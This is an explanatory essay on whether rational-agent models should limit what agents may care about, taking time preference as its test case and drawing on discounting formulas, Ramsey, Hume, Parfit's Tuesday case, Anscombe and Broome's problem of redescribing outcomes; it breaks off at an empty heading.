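# Should a Model of Rational Agents Limit What They Can Care About? The Case of Time Preference

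## Preferences, utility and discounting: the basic ideas

Time preference is caring less about something because it comes later. A person who takes one biscuit today instead of two tomorrow may be showing time preference, though the choice alone does not prove it. Economists and philosophers study such choices with models of rational agents, which are simplified accounts of how beliefs and preferences lead to actions. They disagree about whether these models should also restrict what an agent may care about. Time preference is a good test case because nearly everyone seems to have it, yet many economists have thought it a mistake.

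### One biscuit or two

Ada, the person with the biscuits, is the agent. The options she chooses between, "one biscuit today" and "two biscuits tomorrow", are outcomes. An outcome can be anything the model lets an agent have preferences about, up to a whole history of the world. Ada prefers one outcome to another if she judges it more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preference in roughly this way, which makes it a judgement that explains a choice. Some economists instead use "preference" to mean whatever a person picks or is disposed to pick. In that sense, an observer can see Ada's preference when she chooses, whereas in the first sense the observer still has to infer it.

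This is hard to work out partly because it depends on Ada's beliefs. She may doubt, for example, that tomorrow's biscuits will turn up. To combine beliefs and preferences, decision theorists use a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. If the numbers record only the order of her preferences, then 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 do equally well. Adding or averaging such numbers makes no sense, because stretching the scale could change which option comes out ahead. To make the gaps between the numbers meaningful, decision theorists need more information, which they usually get by asking about gambles.

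We can set the utility of "no biscuits" at 0 and the utility of "two biscuits tomorrow, for certain" at 1. We then find the gamble between two biscuits tomorrow and nothing that Ada considers exactly as good as one biscuit today. If she is indifferent when the chance of winning is three quarters, one biscuit today has a utility of 0.75. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In the standard theory, the agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

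Suppose Ada thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that tomorrow's biscuits will arrive. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is less than the 0.75 she gets from today's biscuit, so she eats it. She still prefers two biscuits tomorrow to one today and would wait if she trusted the promise, so her choice reflects doubt rather than impatience.

### Two ways to fault a preference

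Whether Ada could want the wrong thing depends on two questions that recur throughout this report. The first is what makes a set of preferences consistent. The second is whether a single preference can be faulted for what it is about.

The first idea is that preferences should be consistent. Suppose Ada prefers a biscuit to an apple, an apple to cheese, and cheese to a biscuit. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the biscuit would need a higher number than itself. Ada can also be exploited. If she starts with a biscuit, she will pay a penny to swap it for cheese, another to swap the cheese for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a biscuit, which leaves her with what she started with, minus three pennies. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Many philosophers think the lost pennies only reveal the fault in her preferences and do not explain it, since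 hardly anyone will ever meet such a trader, but most agree that there is a fault.

Ada's three preferences are inconsistent together, though none is odd by itself. A requirement that an agent's attitudes be consistent with one another is called a structural requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), an observer can tell that someone has broken such a requirement without knowing anything about their circumstances or deciding which of the conflicting attitudes they should give up. For example, someone who intends to go to medical school and believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, but does not intend to take it, is being inconsistent whether or not medicine would suit them.

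Staking one's life savings on a horse race is a different sort of mistake. The gambler's attitudes may be coherent, but the gambler has not responded to strong reasons against the bet. A substantive requirement on preferences is a demand that an agent care, or not care, about particular things. An example would be the requirement not to care less about next year merely because it is next year. This requirement expresses temporal neutrality, the view that when something happens gives no reason to care more or less about it.

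Philosophers argue about how deep this distinction goes. Some, including John Broome, use "rationality" only for coherence. Their disagreement with other philosophers may be partly verbal, since they accept that people have reasons for and against what they do. Others try to derive one kind of requirement from the other. The rough distinction is enough for Ada's case. Her preference for one biscuit today doesn't conflict with anything else we know she wants or believes, so anyone who thinks it irrational must either find another attitude that it conflicts with or defend a substantive requirement.

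A model is content-neutral if it has only structural requirements, which constrain how preferences fit together but not what they are about. Normative decision theory is presented as content-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject describes "a minimal account of rationality" that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

### The discounted utility formula

Most choices with a time element involve more than two dates, so economists work with streams: so much today, so much tomorrow, and so on. Write x0 for what the agent gets now, x1 for what she gets one period later, and u for the utility of getting it at the time. The value of the stream as she sees it today is

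U = u(x0) + D(1)u(x1) + D(2)u(x2) + ...

The discount function D(t) is the weight the agent now gives to utility that arrives after a delay t. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, compares it to an exchange rate, with the future as the foreign country. D(0) = 1 because present utility needs no conversion. The formula does not require the weights to fall as the delay grows. An agent whose D(t) is 1 at every delay is temporally neutral, and the formula even allows an agent to give later utility more weight than present utility. The sum does require the sizes of the differences between utilities to be meaningful, since otherwise a change of scale could reverse the ranking of two streams.

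The best-known special case is exponential discounting, where the agent takes off the same proportion in every period, so that D(t) = d^t. The number d is the discount factor. Let Ada's be 0.8 per day, and to keep the sums easy let each biscuit give one unit of utility. A stream of one biscuit today, two tomorrow and three the day after is then worth

1 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.64 × 3) = 1 + 1.6 + 1.92 = 4.52

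to her today, against 6 with no discounting. Turn the stream round, with three biscuits first and one last, and it is worth 3 + 1.6 + 0.64 = 5.24. The biscuits are the same and only their dates have changed. Economists often quote a discount rate ρ (rho) instead of the factor, with d = 1/(1 + ρ), so a factor of 0.8 is a rate of 25 per cent a day.

With a discount factor of 0.8, Ada would wait for two biscuits, since 0.8 × 2 is more than 1. If she were certain of getting them tomorrow, the formula would have her take the single biscuit today only if her discount factor were below a half. An exponential discounter who halves the weight of utility every day gives utility a week away less than a hundredth of its present weight, and utility a month away about a billionth. No one who brushes their teeth to prevent later decay discounts the future that steeply. So if Ada takes the single biscuit,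 either her discounting is not exponential, and is steep over the first day and shallow afterwards, or something else affects her choice. She may be hungry now, or the second biscuit may please her less than the first. If it adds only half a unit of utility, a discount factor just under two thirds is low enough for her to take the single biscuit.

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes. They use "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. This narrower notion is also called pure time preference, which means giving future utility less weight only because it is delayed, not because of risk, growth or changed tastes.

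### Money, goods and utility

People discount money, goods and utility, and the three rates can be quite different.

Discounting money is easily confused with discounting utility. Suppose anyone can borrow or lend at 5 per cent, and someone offers Ada £100 now or £110 in a year. However impatient she is, she should take the £110, because she can borrow £104 against it, spend that today, and have a little left after repaying the loan. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, made the general point that a person who can borrow and lend freely at a given rate must discount money at that rate, whatever their rate for utility. This is a problem for many experiments. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, searched for papers that measure time preference and found that more than 60 per cent used choices between earlier and later payments of money. Treating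 these as choices about utility requires assuming that people consume each payment as soon as it arrives, which is true only of people who cannot borrow or save, or who never look ahead.

How much someone discounts goods depends partly on how much they will already have. If Ada expects a full tin of biscuits tomorrow, an extra biscuit then is worth less to her than an extra biscuit today, so she will discount biscuits even if she doesn't discount utility at all. The economist Irving Fisher showed in 1930 how to separate discounting goods from discounting utility. The rate at which someone will give up consumption this year for consumption next year depends on both their time preference and how much they consume in each year. When they consume the same amount in both years, the rate reflects only pure time preference.

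Market interest rates do not directly reveal time preference. If people insist on 4 per cent interest before they will lend, it does not follow that they discount the future at 4 per cent. Ramsey's equations show why. Someone who saves and spends as well as they can by their own lights will save until a pound spent today is worth the same to them as a pound plus interest spent next year. Interest gives them a reason to wait. Pure time preference, at a rate ρ, gives them a reason to spend now, and so does the prospect of being richer next year, because they would then get less out of an extra pound. In Ramsey's version, the value of extra consumption falls over time at a rate equal to the interest rate minus ρ.

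Now let consumption grow at a rate g, and let η (eta) be the percentage by which extra consumption loses value when consumption rises by 1 per cent. The value of extra consumption then falls at the rate η × g. Setting the two expressions equal gives what economists now call the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the interest rate. Say that it is 4 per cent, that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, and that η is 2. Growth then accounts for 2 × 2 = 4 per cent, and pure time preference is zero. The 4 per cent reflects no impatience at all, only the expectation of being better off. If η is 1 instead, growth accounts for 2 per cent and pure time preference for the other 2. The same market rate fits both cases, so anyone who wants ρ has to find η and g by some other route. (Actual interest rates also reflect inflation and the risk of default, which the formula leaves out.)

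A further difficulty is that patient and impatient people face the same market interest rate and differ instead in how fast their spending grows. With an interest rate of 4 per cent and η at 1, someone whose ρ is 1 per cent lets consumption rise by 3 per cent a year, while someone whose ρ is 6 per cent spends heavily now and lets it fall by 2 per cent a year. Ramsey concluded that in a society of families that live for ever and discount at different rates, the thrifty end up with all the enjoyment that income can bring and the rest live at bare subsistence. The interest rate normally equals pure time preference only when everyone discounts at the same rate and consumption has stopped growing, and Ramsey thought an economy might take centuries to reach that state.

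A person can care about money, goods or utility for their own sake or as a means to something else. Someone who wants £100 sooner in order to invest it cares about timing as a means, as does someone who wants the biscuit now because tomorrow's may never come. These preferences rest on beliefs, so an onlooker can criticise them by arguing that the investment is bad or that the promise of a biscuit tomorrow is reliable. Pure time preference doesn't rest on such beliefs. Someone who has it cares about the delay itself, and would still care after learning that the later pleasure was certain and just as great. Arguments over whether time preference is irrational are about this attitude. Whether people actually have it, or only have doubts and appetites that produce the same behaviour, is an empirical question.

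### Where the model came from

Economists had written about impatience for a century before anyone reduced it to a single number. In 1834, John Rae explained it by a mix of motives, including the uncertainty of life, the pull of immediate pleasures, self-restraint and the wish to leave something to one's heirs. Fisher's longer list also included fashion.

Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save. His main answer gives later enjoyments full weight. He wrote that discounting them is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The resulting saving rate was very high. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Although he had condemned discounting on the first page, he later worked out what happens if people discount utility at a constant rate, and the formula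 above comes from that part of the paper. His example was a rate of about three quarters of a per cent a year, at which utility now counts for about twice as much as utility a century later. Few Cambridge economists of the 1930s were persuaded by any of the paper, and according to Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, it lay forgotten for about thirty-five years.

Paul Samuelson gave the discounted sum its standard form in 1937, in a short article. As Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, the article's main aim was to find a way to measure utility. Samuelson's idea was to give a person a sum of money to spend over a period, at a known rate of interest, and observe how they spread their spending. If the person maximises a discounted sum of utilities, and the discount rate is known, an observer can infer the shape of their utility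 function from the pattern of spending. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate for simplicity. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he denied that his kind of utility had any connection with welfare or any bearing on ethical judgements of policy.

Economists adopted the formula almost immediately anyway, both to describe behaviour and to guide public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the familiar compound interest formula. The idea that a rational person must discount exponentially came later. Callender traces it to a 1955 article by the economist Robert Strotz on whether people will still want to carry out their earlier plans.

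## The argument for leaving the content of preferences open

Suppose Ada needs a painful dental treatment. If she has it this month, she will feel 6 units of pain. If she waits until next year, the tooth will be worse and she will feel 10. She is sure she will be alive next year, and she knows each unit will feel just as bad then. She waits anyway, because she gives next year's pain half weight, so the 10 units count as only 5.

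Nothing in a content-neutral model makes this irrational. In the following argument for using such a model, an end is anything a person wants for its own sake.

1. A model of rational agents is an account of how someone's ends and beliefs lead to choices.
2. A limit on which ends someone may have needs a justification, and the demand for consistency does not supply one.
3. A model that excludes some ends misdescribes every agent who has them.
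4. So the model should exclude no ends.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and an opponent can reject it. Podgorski (2025) points out in *Rationality and Time Bias* that some philosophers take rationality to be about responding properly to reasons. They will say that a rational agent also has to want what there is reason to want, so a model that starts from whatever ends the agent has leaves out part of what rationality requires.

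Premise 2 is right about consistency. Someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason has not contradicted herself, and if anything is wrong with her preference, it is a different fault from that of circular preferences. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who opposes time preference, treats the rule against arbitrary preferences as an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski thinks this mislabels the rule, and Ada's case supports that view, since postponing the dentist is no more inconsistent than taking the early biscuit was. But limits on ends could come from something other than consistency, and the argument fails unless that possibility is ruled out, which premise 2 does not do.

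Premise 3 has a different problem. If misdescribing real people were enough reason to drop a requirement, we would also have to drop the ban on circular preferences, since people do sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Defenders of the ban reply that the model sets a standard for rational agents and that people with circular preferences fall short of it. Someone who wants to limit ends can give the same reply, so misdescription is an objection only if the model is meant to describe people.

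### Describing, judging and building

The support for the conclusion therefore depends on the model's purpose. *Decision Theory FAQ* distinguishes normative decision theory, which studies what an ideal agent would choose, from descriptive decision theory, which studies how people actually choose, and prescriptive decision theory, which studies how imperfect agents can do better. People who design artificial agents use the same models for another purpose.

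An economist who wants to predict how many people will save for old age gains nothing by assuming that everyone cares about old age. Premise 3 applies here, and its support is empirical, because people want many things, some of them odd, and a model that rules out the odd ones will be wrong about the people who want them. But if people turn out to be inconsistent, the economist has no more reason to assume consistency than to limit what people care about. *Decision Theory FAQ* mentions replicated experiments in which people fail to maximise expected utility in predictable ways. Descriptive modellers routinely restrict ends, partly because a model that could fit any choice might predict none, but these restrictions are guesses about people that evidence can overturn.

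Evidence about whether people discount the future can't settle whether it is rational to do so. If rational agents never discount the future, a survey finding that everyone does would show only that nobody is fully rational. Anyone who defends an open model as a theory of rational choice has to argue that no end is irrational in itself.

Leaving the content of preferences open is mostly a convenience for the designer of an artificial agent. A programmer can write planning software that accepts any utility function, much as a route-finder accepts any destination. The same software could run a machine that looks for cures or one that makes as many paperclips as possible, and both would do better with accurate beliefs than with false ones. None of this requires a theory of which ends are rational. But the software can't do anything without a utility function, and whoever supplies one chooses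 the machine's ends and is responsible for them.

Time preference is one of the things the designer has to decide, and the software would run with or without discounting, so whether it runs can't settle the choice. A machine with no discounting in its utility function will still often work on nearer results first, because it can predict and influence them better. As its predictions improve, it will look further ahead. If its utility function does include discounting, the machine will continue to care less about next year, however well it can predict what will happen then.

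### Hume and the scratched finger

The best-known argument that no end is irrational in itself comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, his word for both desires and emotions.

Hume argued that we use reason in two ways. We use it to trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, which matters to action only when we have a use for the answer. A merchant adds up what he owes someone because he wants to pay it. We also use reason to discover causes and effects, which matter to action only if we already care about one of them. Learning that a road leads to the sea makes no difference to a person who doesn't want to go there. On Hume's view, reason directs impulses that come from elsewhere, and since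 only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back, reason alone cannot resist a passion.

His second argument was that a passion can't be false, because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. Being angry is like being thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high, and it makes no sense to ask whether being more than five foot high is true. So a passion can be unreasonable only through a belief that comes with it, as when I fear something that doesn't exist or choose means that won't get me what I want. Even then, he said, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion.

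Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does nothing "contrary to reason", and neither does someone who accepts their own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. He added that a person may, without offending reason, prefer their own "acknowledg'd lesser good" to their greater, which is closer to Ada's case. Ada wants to wait even though she acknowledges that the treatment will hurt more next year. If she believed it would hurt less, she would be making a mistake, and her wish to wait ought to vanish once the dentist corrected her, just as Hume's longing for a fruit ceased when he learned it didn't taste as he had supposed.

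A modern decision theorist can perhaps use less of this argument than many assume. The claim that passions represent nothing fits thirst well, but it fits preferences badly if preferring one outcome to another means judging it more desirable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, because judgements can be mistaken. To keep the argument, a theorist who adopts that definition would have to add that there are no facts about desirability to be mistaken about, or that such judgements only report the agent's own attitudes.

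The argument for leaving ends open also does not support the structural requirements that decision theorists keep. Hume recognises only two faults, relying on false suppositions and choosing inadequate means, and a person with circular preferences need not be guilty of either. Podgorski points out that one can deny that there are reasons for preferences and still think that self-defeating or inconsistent desires are irrational, but the second claim needs its own defence.

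Economists came to leave the content of preferences open later, and for reasons of method. In 1871 W. S. Jevons still thought that future pleasures and pains should move us as strongly as present ones, discounted only for uncertainty. Economists later stopped judging what people want and checked only whether their preferences were consistent, a period that Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, calls "preferences are preferences", a label taken from Callender. By Greene's account, these economists disliked impatience as much as Jevons had, but they could no longer criticise it directly, so they criticised impatient people for changing their plans. This is a conjecture about motives, though it would explain why a profession that claimed to be neutral about tastes came to approve of one discount function and disapprove of others. Greene thinks that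 if we may ever criticise the content of a preference, we should start with caring less about the future.

An economist can decline to judge tastes because judging them is someone else's job. This position is much weaker than Hume's because it leaves open whether some tastes are irrational.

### Wrong without being irrational

Hume claimed that a person who would let the world be destroyed to save a finger from a scratch has made no error in reasoning, even though that person is a monster. He explained our horror by other means. Some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them, and he thought people mistake them for reason. On this view, when we call it unreasonable to sacrifice everyone else for a finger, we object out of benevolence. He called the power of calm passions to prevail over violent ones "strength of mind". If Ada puts off the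 dentist because dread overwhelms her calmer concern for her own good, he could say that she lacks strength of mind.

The same separation is useful with time preference. *Against Discount Rates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the idea that it is 5 per cent more important for a poor family to have clean water in 2008 than for a similar family to have it in 2009. The post condemns this as "pure discrimination", comparable to discriminating by race. That is a moral complaint about unfairness to the second family, and it does not depend on the person who discounts being inconsistent. The post separately complains that anyone whose discounting is not exponential will end up fighting their own future selves. This complaint about inconsistency does not apply to an official who discounts every family's water exponentially, but the complaint about unfairness still does.

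So a supporter of the open model can condemn the official. It is less clear that the same moral complaint applies to Ada, because the person she burdens is herself. It applies only if people can wrong their own future selves, and a model of choice doesn't have to answer that ethical question.

### The man who does not mind Tuesdays

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain next Wednesday. He has no strange theory about Tuesdays, and when one arrives he minds the pain like anybody else. Parfit thought such patterns of concern irrational "in the clearest way", because they draw an arbitrary line based on a merely positional property.

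If Parfit is right, the open model is wrong as a theory of rational choice. But Podgorski notes that the man in Parfit's example is odd in two ways. He distinguishes Tuesdays from other days, and future Tuesdays from present ones. The second oddity makes him change his mind every week, and a defender of the open model could object to that on structural grounds without saying anything about Tuesdays.

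Podgorski therefore substitutes Garfield, who specially dislikes pain on Mondays, whether they are past, present or future. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. He is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. Let the operation cost 2 units of pain with anaesthetic and 8 without, and suppose he counts Monday's pain five times over. Monday's operation then scores −10 and Tuesday's −8, so he picks Tuesday. Every option gets a number, which means he can't prefer in a circle, and his ranking stays the same as the week goes by. (The discounted utility formula still has no place for him if the same D(t) applies every day, because his weights depend on the date and not on the delay. The formula is less open than decision theory in general.)

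The charge against Garfield has to be that the difference between Monday and Tuesday is arbitrary, meaning that it gives him no reason to prefer one day's pain to the other's. It isn't enough that the two pains are no different in themselves. My child's pain may be no different in itself from a stranger's, and few people think it irrational to care more about my child's. The charge doesn't apply to a taste for chocolate over vanilla, because someone who enjoys chocolate more has a reason to choose it, whereas Garfield doesn't enjoy Tuesday's pain any more than Monday's.

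A follower of Hume will reply that intrinsic preferences never have reasons behind them, so Garfield's is no different from any other in this respect. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson hold that some grounds for a preference are neutral, neither for it nor against it, and that we may prefer things on neutral grounds, just as we may do anything morality doesn't forbid. A third reply is that Garfield's preference itself gives him a reason to have it. On one common theory of well-being, a person's life goes better when they get what they want. Garfield wants his pain to fall on Tuesdays, so having it then is better for him in one respect, and that gives him a reason to prefer it. His original preference could not have rested on a reason that it created, but he could start with an arbitrary preference, notice that satisfying it would now be good for him, and go on preferring Tuesdays for that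 reason.

Anyone who judges Garfield to be arbitrary has to reject all of these views. Parfit was willing to, because he thought the irrationality so obvious that any theory unable to account for it must be false. Others may find the theories more credible than their reaction to a hypothetical man, and Podgorski leaves the choice to readers.

### Street's consistent eccentric

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks our reasons depend on what we already value, tried to weaken the reaction itself. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, describes two ways she reads Parfit's case.

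On one reading, the man's preferences reverse at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday to spare himself a smaller pain later, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. It is almost as if another person took over his body once a week. We may then be disturbed because Monday's man is mistreating someone who objects, and that would be a moral worry.

On the other reading, the man doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street asks us to vividly imagine him in pain but calm, perhaps like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the heat of burning coals. If he isn't suffering in the ordinary way, it seems sensible for him to schedule his pains for Tuesdays.

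The blog post objects that Street has described the wrong person for the test. Her character, whom the post calls Indy, has a mind that changes in a weekly cycle. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he would one day notice that pain had stopped bothering him and conclude that it must be Tuesday. His preference follows a difference in how the pain feels. The test needs a man who has the same psychology every day and treats Tuesdays differently because they are Tuesdays. If he wrongly believed it was Wednesday, a Tuesday pain would be agony for him.

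To tell the two apart, the post describes a choice involving a machine that can produce any experience. Indy can suffer intensely on Tuesday, if necessary after the machine brainwashes him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and simply hadn't been suffering then. If he picks Tuesday, he no longer has the calm that made him seem reasonable.

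This answers the monk example, but it doesn't identify what is irrational about a man who knowingly picks Tuesday. The post concludes only that he seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever. A defender of the open model can agree that he is making a terrible choice and that his friends should stop him, and still ask which of his attitudes conflict. Nobody in this exchange has identified any that do. The case against him rests on intuition, and Street's example makes that intuition a little less trustworthy by showing how easily we can fail to hold the badness of the pain fixed while we think about the date.

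Ada's preference is easier to defend than Garfield's preference about Tuesdays. Caring less about next year is common, and many people who do so seem sane. But a critic can reply that if nearness is just another position in time, her preference is the same as his, only more familiar, and its being common does not justify it.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason. It isn't a symbol to him, he sees nothing delightful in it, and he isn't eager to have something of his own. Anscombe doubted that "want" means anything here. As Bond explains her view in *On Desiring the Desirable*, a person who wants a thing must see it as good in some respect, and that respect must be one of the many real forms of good. The person can be wrong about the thing, as when someone wants mud to soothe a rash and it won't.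 But soothing a rash has to be a recognisable sort of good, or we can't make sense of the idea that they want the mud.

Hume's argument doesn't answer this objection, because Anscombe isn't accusing the man of bad reasoning. If she is right, nobody has the desire, so a model that leaves it out misdescribes no one. Premise 3 would then be true but would give no reason to include the man's supposed desire in the model.

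Whether the man prefers the mud depends on what the modeller means by "preference". If a preference is a disposition to choose, he plainly has one. He will pay a pound for the mud, and perhaps not two, so an observer can assign it a utility and predict what he will do next. If a preference is a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another, a man who sees nothing desirable in mud doesn't prefer it, and the utility an observer assigns to it measures something more like a compulsion. Modellers who use the second sense can accept Anscombe's condition without ruling out many preferences, since so many things count as forms of good.

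Ada's preference has two parts, the wish to avoid pain this month and the extra weight she gives to pain that comes soon. The first part easily passes this test, because avoiding pain is as recognisable a good as any. If she is asked what is good about the pain coming later, she might say that she will have a pleasant summer first, but that reason isn't pure time preference. If she can say only that it comes later, then for the second part of her preference she is in roughly the same position as the man with the mud. Anscombe's condition, as Bond states it, is about what a person can want at all. It may or may not also cover how strongly they want it, and Ada's defence depends on its not doing so.

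### Ends that are irrational in themselves

A list of repellent examples is not enough to show that some ends are irrational. Podgorski argues that the people best placed to call preferences arbitrary are those who hold that rationality requires our desires to match what is valuable, and that what is valuable doesn't depend much on what we desire. Without the second claim, Garfield could make something valuable just by wanting it.

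Appealing to self-interest doesn't show that Garfield is irrational. He chooses 8 units of pain over 2, which is worse for him, but people who give up comfort to make beautiful things or to help a friend also choose what is worse for themselves, and they don't seem irrational. A weaker requirement is that a rational person must care about their own good to some extent. Garfield meets this requirement, though he also cares about Mondays. To rule out that extra concern, we would need to show that it is arbitrary, and the appeal to self-interest was meant to avoid relying on that charge.

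Appealing to "prudential rationality" doesn't help the critic either. Garfield fails by that standard, but we could just as easily define a "Monday-prudential rationality" by which he does very well. The critic has to show that the first standard has authority over him and the second doesn't, and that no other legitimate concern can outweigh the first.

Giving up the open model allows us to criticise Ada's preference, but it takes a further argument to show that the criticism is correct. If the badness of her treatment depends only on how much it hurts, then 10 is worse than 6 and her preference is mistaken. However, someone could accept the whole picture of objective value, condemn Garfield, and still argue that nearness matters even though Mondays don't.

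### Ends that survive reflection

An intermediate view holds that an end is acceptable if the person would keep it after full information or careful reflection. The philosopher Donald Hubin allows rational criticism of desires that would not survive some kind of reflection or therapy. This view forbids no end in advance, but it requires more than consistency, since a desire can be consistent with everything else a person wants and still disappear when they think about it carefully. It also goes further than Hume, who would correct our beliefs and leave the passions to follow, because someone may believe every relevant fact about next year without ever having pictured it.

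Garfield probably passes this test, because we can stipulate that he is fully informed and content with his preference. The man with the mud might pass too, if he still wants it after a long conversation. The test therefore can't be relied on to exclude the hard cases.

Leaving the content of preferences open is more useful in ordinary cases. Ramsey attributed discounting to weakness of the imagination. If that is why Ada wants to put off the dentist until next year, then picturing next year's visit as clearly as this month's should change her mind. If she pictures it clearly and still wants to wait, this approach does not fault her preference. Two people could therefore make the same choice and deserve different verdicts, and the choice alone would not show which of them had failed to imagine the future clearly.

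The test is weak because it doesn't specify which changes a preference must survive. A blow to the head would also remove some of Ada's preferences, but that wouldn't discredit them. Defenders of the test have to say which changes count as improvements without relying on a view about which preferences are good. If vivid thought about next year counts, then perhaps vivid thought about this month should too, and that might make her dread the nearer appointment more. We could require her to picture both equally vividly, but someone who thinks nearer pain deserves more attention will ask why. Answering that time doesn't matter would rely on the kind of view about preferences that the test has to avoid.

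## Does a model that allows every preference say anything?

Under a content-neutral model, someone with circular preferences is irrational, but Garfield and Ada at the dentist's are not. Critics doubt that the model's users can justify calling even circular preferences irrational. If we may describe the options in as much detail as we like, we can always redescribe them so that the preferences are no longer circular. A model with no limits on ends would then have no limits of any kind.

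### Three swaps

An agent has an object, A, and ten dollars. A trader offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging a dollar for each swap, and will leave if the agent refuses any offer. The agent would take each offer even if no others were coming. The agent accepts all three and ends up with A and seven dollars. Refusing the first offer would have left the agent with A and all ten dollars.

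Suppose the agent cares only about what they finish with. They prefer B and $9 to A and $10, C and $8 to B and $9, and A and $7 to C and $8. Like most people, they also prefer A and $10 to A and $7. These four preferences form a circle, so no utility function can represent them, just as none can represent Ada's circle of biscuit, apple and cheese.

Now let the outcomes be whole histories. There are four, and we can number them like this:

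| What happens | Final holding | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses the first offer | A and $10 | 0 |
| The agent swaps once, then refuses | B and $9 | 1 |
| The agent swaps twice, then refuses | C and $8 | 2 |
| The agent swaps three times | A and $7 | 3 |

Accepting every offer is now the best plan, and the agent's ranking is no longer circular. It was circular because A counted as the same outcome at the beginning and the end. The new description splits A into "A, having never traded" and "A, having gone all the way round", so the agent pays three dollars for a round of trades it likes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, compares this to air travel. A passenger who flies out and back has paid to end up back home and doesn't feel cheated.

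The same recipe works for any behaviour if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else it might have done. An online post, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, extends this to every object in the universe, so even a stone is a perfect maximiser. The three swaps require only preferences that depend on the time, not on whole histories. If the agent values B most at one o'clock, C most at two and A most at three, each swap can be worth the dollar it costs.

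### Which differences may matter

John Broome used this problem against a position he calls moderate Humeanism. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes an extreme Humean as someone who thinks no preference can be irrational and adds no further requirement. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference can be irrational but thinks some combinations of preferences are. Anyone who offers a content-neutral model as a theory of rational choice is a moderate Humean.

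In Broome's example, a man called Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. These preferences form a circle, yet Maurice seems sensible enough. The usual remedy is to treat staying at home with cowardice and staying at home without it as different options. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

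Splitting outcomes can make less sensible preferences consistent just as easily. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb whose only aim is a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. But if "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, the violation disappears. We can split outcomes by their alternatives whatever the options are, and if we do, transitivity rules out no preferences at all.

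To prevent this, we need a rule about which differences between outcomes may matter. Broome gives two versions. In the first, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the second, outcomes that don't differ in this way may still count as different, but rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. In Broome's view, cowardice counts as such a difference because it makes staying at home a worse outcome. But whatever Herb feels about Volkswagen presumably doesn't make Fiat a worse investment.

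Either version is a substantive requirement, since it forbids Herb to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other, whatever else he wants. A moderate Humean can't accept that requirement, but without it she can't condemn any circular preferences. Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted in Mamou, 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*).

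Broome's rule is hard to apply. Filipović gives Maurice a different reason for not staying at home. He would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly, having just turned down the real ones. Perhaps feeling silly makes the evening worse in the way that cowardice does. To find out, we would have to know whether it is reasonable for Maurice to care about feeling silly, which is what we wanted to use the rule to decide. But this difficulty doesn't help the moderate Humean, who still has no rule.

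### Choices that nobody can face

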